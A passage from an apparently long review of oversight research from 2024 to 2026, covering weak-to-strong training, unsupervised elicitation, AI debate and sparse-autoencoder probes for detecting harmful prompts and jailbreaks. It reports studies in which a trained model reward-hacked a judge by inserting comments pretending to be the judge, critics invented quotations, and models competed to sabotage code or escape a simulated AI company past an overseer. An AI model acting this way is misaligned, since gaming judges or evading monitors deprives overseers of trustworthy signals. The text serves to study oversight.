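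### The role of different mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether a supervisor also teaches its student something new. They measured how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

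In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agreed on 91%, their similarity would be 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer.

The researchers trained three strong models under each of four weak supervisors on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss. Strong models gained less when their mistakes before training were more similar to their supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between the models. It fell to −0.35 after controlling for those differences but was still statistically significant.

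On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but a strong model trained on correct labels got right, the student answered 71.9% correctly, which suggests that training elicited knowledge it already had. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong, the student still answered 42.2% correctly. Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though some of it may be luck, since two training runs of the same model rarely make identical mistakes.

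The average scores suggest that OpenAI's strong ceiling, the score of a strong model trained on correct labels, may be too low:

| Model | Average accuracy | Points above the untrained strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% | 0 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% | 11.2 |
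| Strong model that also had all of the supervisor's knowledge | 89.2% | 14.1 |

These averages give the student a PGR of 46% with the usual ceiling and 33% with the higher one. The table also counts somewhat against EleutherAI's guess that weak labels already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows, because correct labels added almost 4 points more. However, the strong model may have gained those points by learning new things from the correct labels.

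### What the explanations predict for larger models

Under Charikar's theory, a larger student can usually represent the truth more closely, which makes a gain more likely. But it can also represent the supervisor's mistakes more closely, and a student that could copy its supervisor perfectly would gain nothing. The first effect presumably outweighed the second on OpenAI's language tasks, where PGR rose with student size, but the theory does not imply that it always will.

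Goel's findings are a little more worrying. The researchers compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If supervisors' and students' mistakes also became more similar, students would have less to gain. But the researchers compared models of similar ability, while weak-to-strong training pairs models of very different ability, whose mistakes may stay different.

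OpenAI had already warned that future models might find human mistakes easy to copy, and both theories imply that the gain would then shrink.

### Recovery scores above 100%

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, March 2025) reported PGRs above 100% on mathematics problems. The weak model first answered each question ten times, and the researchers trained the strong model only on the questions where enough of those answers agreed. The trained model then answered the discarded questions. The researchers again kept only the consistent answers, and retrained the original strong model on both sets.

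The second stage was meant to recover hard questions, because strict filtering made the labels more accurate but left mostly easy problems. When the filter kept only questions that the weak Llama 3 model answered the same way all ten times, the strong model scored 22.6% on the difficult MATH test after the first stage, below the weak model's 23.8%.

| Models and test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Plain student | Best two-stage student | PGR, plain | PGR, two-stage |
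|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (school maths) | 74.8% | 80.4% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 7% | 121% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 36% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 51% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 66% | 127% |

The improvement over plain training is large, but the lead over the ceiling is small. DeepSeek's 127% on MATH comes from 11 extra correct answers out of 500, and it is the best result from 13 combinations of filtering thresholds, whose results ranged from 73% to 127%. On a test set of about 5,000 questions, the same student had a PGR of 107% and led the ceiling by 0.8 percentage points. The student's score and the ceiling each have a standard error of about 0.6 points from sampling alone, so the student may not have passed the ceiling.

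Even so, the ceiling is only the result of one training recipe, since a student can roughly match it without correct labels. The students learned from step-by-step solutions written by a model, which may be easier to learn from than the datasets' own solutions. The supervisors were also finished chat models, which their developers had already trained on a great deal of other data. A better recipe for using the correct labels might well have raised the ceiling and lowered every PGR in the table.

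A PGR of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a student has reached its full ability. The problem also affects scaling curves. If a standard recipe draws out less of a large model's ability than a small one's, the ceiling will be too low, especially for large models, and PGR will rise with size even if weak supervision works no better. Filtering has remained a popular way to raise PGR. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and describes its results as nearly lossless.

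### Supervisors and students that see different data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor learns from one half of a dataset and labels the other half, so the two halves are alike. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied what happens when the two sets of data differ. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but doesn't define the right answer. In Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A model that relies on the background misclassifies the minority of birds that appear against the other one.

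The researchers proved that, in a simplified regression problem, the student always beats its supervisor if the minority share is the same in both halves and there are enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can end up worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

Tests on four image datasets gave similar results. When the supervisor had learned from the original, skewed photographs, the student gained if its own photographs were equally skewed, but the gain fell as the researchers made them more balanced. This complicates using the method, because people would normally expect more balanced data to help.

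Liu and colleagues partly fixed the problem by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with an objective that penalizes disagreement with the weak labels less severely. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The experiments trained only the last layer of image models, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. The mismatch seems likely in practice, since people would supervise future systems on unfamiliar material.

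### Concepts that are not salient

Weak-to-strong training is supposed to work because the right concept is already salient to the strong model, meaning that the model readily uses it when doing the task. Unsupervised elicitation relies on the same idea but starts without labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave a language model unlabelled examples and searched for the set of labels that was most coherent according to the model. Two of the co-authors, Burns and Leike, had worked on OpenAI's original weak-to-strong experiments.

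The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct. It keeps the new label if the whole set becomes more predictable and consistent, and occasionally even if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels it has produced.

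On tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, the method matched training on correct labels. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. It also seemed to improve with scale, though two model sizes are very little evidence for a trend. On the truthfulness test, it did somewhat worse than training on correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and roughly matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one.

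Wen and colleagues also designed a test that they expected their method to fail. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", counted that poem as the better one, and had Llama 70B judge which was better. The model did no better than random guessing, because nothing in its concept of a good poem involves the sun.

Weak-to-strong training might do better on the poems, because even flawed labels would favour the sun more often than not and the student could learn the pattern. But the student would be learning a new rule from its supervisor, so it would be more likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Some of what developers want from an AI system, such as following a company's particular rules, may be more like the sun poems than arithmetic.

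### Three harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough stress test of these related methods. It argues that earlier tests were too easy in three ways: truth was usually the most salient feature of the examples, the data had about as many true cases as false ones, and every question had a definite answer.

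They tested unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard training on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In easy-to-hard training, a model learns from correct labels on easy tasks and then attempts harder ones. Some methods used prompts, including one that repeatedly fed the model's own answers back to it as examples. Others used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One unsupervised probe was trained to find a direction along which a statement and its negation got confident, opposite scores. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

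**Distracting features.** In the first set of tests, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because those features were less salient to the model.

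The researchers used prompts that asked whether political statements were factually correct. Even so, every method except some ensembles, which combine many probes, gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

**Unbalanced data.** The next tests used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 75%. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on them, scored 87% with the larger model but only 67% with the smaller one.

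Imbalanced training data didn't always hurt performance. On maths problems, two unsupervised probes did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were, which surprised the researchers. The probes did much worse when every solution was right.

**Impossible questions.** Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths. A method that treated both kinds of statement identically would get 50%. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that were accurate on the maths.

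The researchers hoped that combining many probes, or mixing unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, would solve these problems. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable.

### What carries over to weak-to-strong training

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or fine-tune any models, so their figures don't estimate how far PGR would fall. Weak-to-strong training also has an advantage over unsupervised methods. If a professor's opinion is unrelated to the truth and the supervisor ignores it, the supervisor's labels will steer the student away from it. The danger is greater when the professor's opinion also sways the supervisor, because the labels then reward the student for following it.

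The problem with unbalanced data carries over most directly, at least to the confidence loss. EleutherAI's version counts a prediction as "yes" if it is above the median of the latest 32 predictions. If 1% of examples are malicious, a group of 32 will usually contain none, but the method will still push about half of the predictions towards "malicious". OpenAI's version has the same weakness.

Students trained with the confidence loss could also plausibly be overconfident on unanswerable questions, since the loss rewards certainty whether or not an answer exists. In separate experiments on harmlessness data, Yao and colleagues found that larger students tended to be worse at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy. Nobody had yet tested weak-to-strong students on unanswerable questions.

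Any of these failures could go unnoticed in use. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. Its developers would have no correct labels to test it on, and they might trust it because of good scores on ordinary benchmarks until it failed badly. Discussing its own positive results, EleutherAI had similarly argued that even if a model generalises as its developers hope, they need a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

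## 2024 to 2026: debate tested with controls and larger capability gaps

Debate is one candidate for a more reliable signal, but the three curves published by July 2024 left it unclear whether better debaters make a judge more accurate.

### What an opponent adds

The NYU group that had introduced consultancy tested whether debate helps because the two sides answer each other or only because the judge hears both. It compared debate with ordinary (single) consultancy and with two new baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the case for each answer separately and the researchers average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case.

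In an early round of experiments, the team made 16 debaters from Llama 2 and Mixtral models. They differed in the underlying model, the training data, whether they had been trained to win, and how many draft arguments they could choose from. Each debater made one argument about a story that the judge, a retrained GPT-4-Turbo, could not read. The judge's accuracy rose with debater skill, though noisily. But it rose almost identically with double consultancy, so plotting only the debates would have wrongly suggested that the trend depended on debate. The two methods also did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.38).

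Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the full study that September in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They gave each debater a second turn and used a single model, Llama 3 8B, at successive stages of training. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and it learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side at the end. This training required no correct answers. They trained consultants in a similar way, rewarding them for persuading a judge who saw only their case.

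The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the starting version. This was the first time judge accuracy rose with debater skill for debaters trained to win. The consultants also became more persuasive, convincing the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

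The rise was shallow, though. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to about 270 Elo points, so accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points per 100 Elo, compared with perhaps 4 to 8 in Khan's study. Ratings from different judges are only roughly comparable. Still, Radhakrishnan's earlier experiment at Anthropic would have had almost no chance of detecting a rise this shallow.

Averaged over all stages of training, the four methods compared as follows:

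| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's case (single consultancy) | 68% |
| Each side's case separately (ensembled consultancy) | 72% |
| Both cases together (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Reading both sides accounts for 7 of the 9 percentage points between single consultancy and debate. One-turn debates, which allow no rebuttals, also led to judgements as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Both rounds of NYU experiments found that the exchange between debaters adds little.

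They differ on the slope, probably because the debaters' skill came from different sources. In the early round, much of it came from better models and better data, and a better model may write more informative arguments whether or not it has an opponent. In the later study, only the training varied, and training helped the judge only when the model faced an opponent. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and mostly repeated themselves. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a different judge, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge. An opponent may therefore help more by making such tricks fail during training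 than by giving the judge information.

### A judge that believed its consultant

In Khan's study, debate's rising curve looked even better next to consultancy's falling one. But Julian Michael, a co-author of the NYU work, acknowledged in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan's AI judge believed consultants about 90% of the time.

The NYU team found the same weakness in its own judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which at first agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though the consultants had not yet been trained to persuade it. The team then retrained the judge on human judges' verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. With the retrained judge, the consultancy curve was flat instead of falling. Debate led single consultancy by 9 percentage points and double consultancy by only 2. With Khan's strongest debater, the lead over single consultancy was 22 points. The two studies also used different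 debaters and questions, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

However, the contrast was only partly an artefact. Real supervisors can also be credulous, and debate protects them in a way consultancy cannot, because a judge who hears two opposing cases can't agree with both.

### A different horizontal axis

People supervising future systems may face a much wider gap in ability than any of these judges did. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) plotted results against that gap. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The models then played four contests, each between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. One was debate, with the judge as overseer. The others were the party game Mafia, a search for sabotage hidden in computer code,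 and a simulated escape from an AI company.

On three of the four sets of debate questions, models with higher general ability were better judges. With a fixed judge, accuracy did not change as the debaters became more capable, although each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to forecast how well a chain of overseers would work. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every link must succeed:

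P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Two links that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. Using the best number of links for each contest, the researchers estimated these success rates when the final system is 400 Elo points above the first overseer:

| Contest | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

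The rates fall further as the gap grows. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, and its curve levels off near 50%. A random player almost never wins the other three contests, so debate's much higher rate doesn't show that it is far ahead of them. The forecast for a 400-point gap also goes well beyond the data, since the models spanned only 274 Elo points from weakest to strongest.

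Debate accuracy can rise or fall as the gap between debaters and judge widens, depending on whether the debaters are stronger or the judge is weaker. Suppose that accuracy rises by 2 percentage points for every 100 Elo of debater ability and by 6 points for every 100 Elo of judge ability, and that a judge and debaters who are all rated 1200 reach 70%. If the debaters improve to 1400, the gap becomes 200 and accuracy rises to 74%. If the debaters stay at 1200 but the judge is rated 1000, the gap is also 200, but accuracy falls to 58%. Khan's curve shows results for debaters of varying ability with a fixed judge. Engels's forecast depends heavily on the judge's ability, and on every link in a chain succeeding.

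Khan's setup is closer to human oversight, but in its main experiment the judge was the same model as the strongest debater. Neither study tested a fixed judge with debaters far more capable than it was.

### People as judges

The studies with human judges test whether debate helps people at all when the debaters have no story that the judge can't see. They compare debate with other methods at a single level of debater skill, so they don't measure how the results change with skill.

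*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged whether specific claims were true, before and after talking either to two GPT-4o debaters or to one GPT-4o consultant. Debaters and consultants could all cite scientific sources. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

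| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics. Those figures are the differences between the final scores for debate and consultancy, and the one for sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Compared with their starting scores, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The gap between the groups arose because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' scores. When they were right at first and a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% of their final answers were right.

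That is good news for debate, since it seems to have worked about equally well for people with opposing views. But much of its lead over consultancy again arose because the researchers had told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are usually right about questions like these, so simply trusting the system is a more relevant baseline.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used that baseline in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and gave each of them four difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. When asked directly, the system answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants read its arguments for both answers before questioning it, which is roughly a one-turn debate.

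After talking to the system, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answers. Seeing arguments for both sides did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who saw them did better on the questions the system got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence, though it concerns the cases that matter most for oversight.

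In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the AI whose answer they were evaluating. The list did not help, as those who received it scored 73% and the others 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This study did not test debate, but the same bias could affect a judge who knows which side the AI favours.

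The newest human results are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is statistically significant, but because only about 90 people read these debates, the final score is just one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

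Results were less consistent for AI judges that had not been given a prior belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising aid for human supervisors but that its benefits may not carry over to weaker AI supervisors.

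### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a condition that could predict which AI judges benefit from debate. They used tasks in which the judge could see the whole problem, the kind on which Google DeepMind had found little benefit from debate in 2024.

In their version, one copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. A second copy, the critic, reads the answer and decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Google DeepMind had also tried this more realistic version of consultancy.

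The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked, in debates | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
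|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 98% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | 53% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 100% | +15.7 |

Only the three large gains are statistically significant, and the first shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge gets a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. That is valuable if developers train on the verdicts, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning.

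The gap in problem-solving ability between the strong model and the judge does not predict these results. It is about 9 percentage points for each of the first two pairs, yet one gained 14.0 points and the other almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead, and both must hold:

1. The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer.
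2. The judge checks what the critic says and does not merely summarise it.

Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. Because the two conditions failed together, the results don't establish which matters more, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The hypothesis is useful because developers could test both conditions on a sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate.

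The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In the pairs that gained, removing every later speech left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For a single judgement, a developer could therefore give the judge an answer and one independent critique, and skip the rebuttals. The NYU team had also found that rebuttals added little. These results support only the first step of the exchange that Irving's theory of debate relies on.

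In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and reported gains for five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the new gains depends on the baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer. Debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's defence had misled the judge. For the Qwen, Gemini and Claude pairs that had gained in May, debate also beat showing the judge only the answer.

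The update also casts some doubt on the second condition. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.875 for reaching the right verdict when the critic was right, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop arises because the questions that critics get wrong are probably harder. Even so, Elasky and colleagues thought the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although the prompts had told the judges to check both sides. The high rates of checking in the May study covered only correct verdicts, so they could not show how often a judge had reached a wrong verdict by following the critic.

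A commenter objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not taking part in an adversarial debate, and that the method amounts to a "scaffolded grader". He also worried that macro-F1 favours methods whose verdicts are split more evenly between "right" and "wrong". The researchers accepted the first point. In response to the second, they reported ordinary accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points for the three pairs that had gained in May. The method therefore did improve results, but by less than macro-F1 suggests. A critic that reports its honest opinion is also a much easier case than one that is trying to win.

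### Training against a judge that cannot learn

Elasky's study measured single judgements. The larger hope for debate is that developers can train a model on a weaker judge's verdicts for a long time without teaching it to fool the judge. Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution.

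In the baseline, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, much as Gao's reward-model experiments would suggest. The model learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

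| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Training on correct answers | 77.3% |

The researchers say debate recovers 45% of the performance gap, measured from the baseline training method. OpenAI's recovery score is instead measured from the weak supervisor, in this case Flash Lite, which solves 66.7% of the problems on its own. By that measure, the baseline recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%.

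The stability matters more than the extra 2 points. When developers have no correct answers, they can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they carry on. This result is better evidence for debate than any of the curves from 2023 and 2024, because the model was under pressure to exploit the judge and the researchers could see whether it did.

This result depended on a word limit, though. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

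They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Giving the solver a second turn to answer the critic now kept the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than Elasky's single judgements suggest, at least when the judge is very weak. With the weakened judge, however, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied in capital letters with accusations of its own.

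## 2025 and 2026: sparse autoencoders tested on practical tasks

OpenAI's scaling laws described how the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) falls as it gains latents, but not whether a lower error makes it more useful. In early 2025, two studies investigated this by using SAEs to detect properties of a text from a language model's activations, a task that linear probes could already do. Researchers train linear probes directly on the activations with labelled examples. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

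### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts in which the user wants help doing harm. A monitor for such prompts has to catch attacks its developers have never seen, so the most important test used prompts unlike the training data.

The team expected SAEs to have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. A probe restricted to a few latents would have to rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new attacks.

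The researchers built 4,046 training examples from harmful requests in HarmBench and harmless ones in Alpaca, two public datasets. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safeguards) to some harmful prompts. They made others innocuous without changing the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocuous requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

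The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection. After disappointing early results, the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations to make the comparison fairer.

The team measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and just over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. They did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. The extra training on chat closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

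In a further experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe could use every direction, but its AUC was consistently lower, which suggests that some of the accuracy was lost because the reconstruction left out useful information.

| SAE | AUC lost, training prompts | AUC lost, similar new prompts | AUC lost, unfamiliar prompts |
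|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With Gemma Scope, the loss was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on the reconstruction would rank roughly one pair in twenty in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations. Testing the SAE only on familiar prompts would have made the reconstruction look nearly lossless for this purpose.

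Smith and colleagues were unsure why the sparse probes did badly. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. Or the right concepts may exist, but the SAE learned them poorly or missed some. The researchers guessed that several of these causes contributed.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might be a bad fit for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published a month before DeepMind's results, tested them on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

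To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

They then asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the other methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data, first without SAE probes as an option and then with them. Choosing the method on validation data matters because someone who trains many SAE probes and reports whichever did best on the test data will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, recalled that SAEs had at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, until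 they found that they could not reliably predict which method would win.

With plenty of clean data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. That was no surprise, since an SAE discards some information. The researchers expected the latents to be more helpful when an ordinary probe has trouble learning, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

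- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of examples positive.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Shifted test data:** eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in the first three conditions, at any level of difficulty. On shifted data they often did worse than logistic regression. For example, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic had found latents in larger models that responded to the same concept in many languages, but a latent's label evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do so.

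Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Those probes used every token in a prompt, while Kantamneni's main experiments used only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes every token but kept ordinary probes to one, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. Their win rate fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt.

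### Lower error without better probes

The study also made three comparisons that bear directly on the 2024 curves, the first of which concerns size. Kantamneni and colleagues tried Gemma Scope SAEs with between roughly 16,000 and 1 million latents and found that size mattered relatively little to how well the probes worked. Under OpenAI's fitted law for SAEs with 32 active latents, the same increase in size would cut error by about 30%. That figure is only a rough guide because the law describes a different kind of SAE on a different model, but it suggests that a large reduction in error did little to improve the probes.

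The second comparison covered eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had improved reconstruction for a given number of active latents. In tests on a smaller Gemma model, probes built on the newer designs were slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. They noted that results on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a separate set of SAE tests, did not improve consistently with newer designs either.

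SAEs with more latents active at once made better probes, and they also reconstruct activations better. So reconstruction error was related to usefulness when the researchers changed the number of active latents, but hardly at all when they changed the SAE's design or its size, which was the horizontal axis of the curves that had attracted so much attention.

Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that larger SAEs contained better single latents for a set of classification tasks. Both findings could be right, because a larger SAE is more likely to have one latent close to the desired concept, but a probe that can combine 16 or 128 latents depends less on having one.

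Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing is itself a proxy, though in their view a better one than reconstruction error.

### DeepMind changes course

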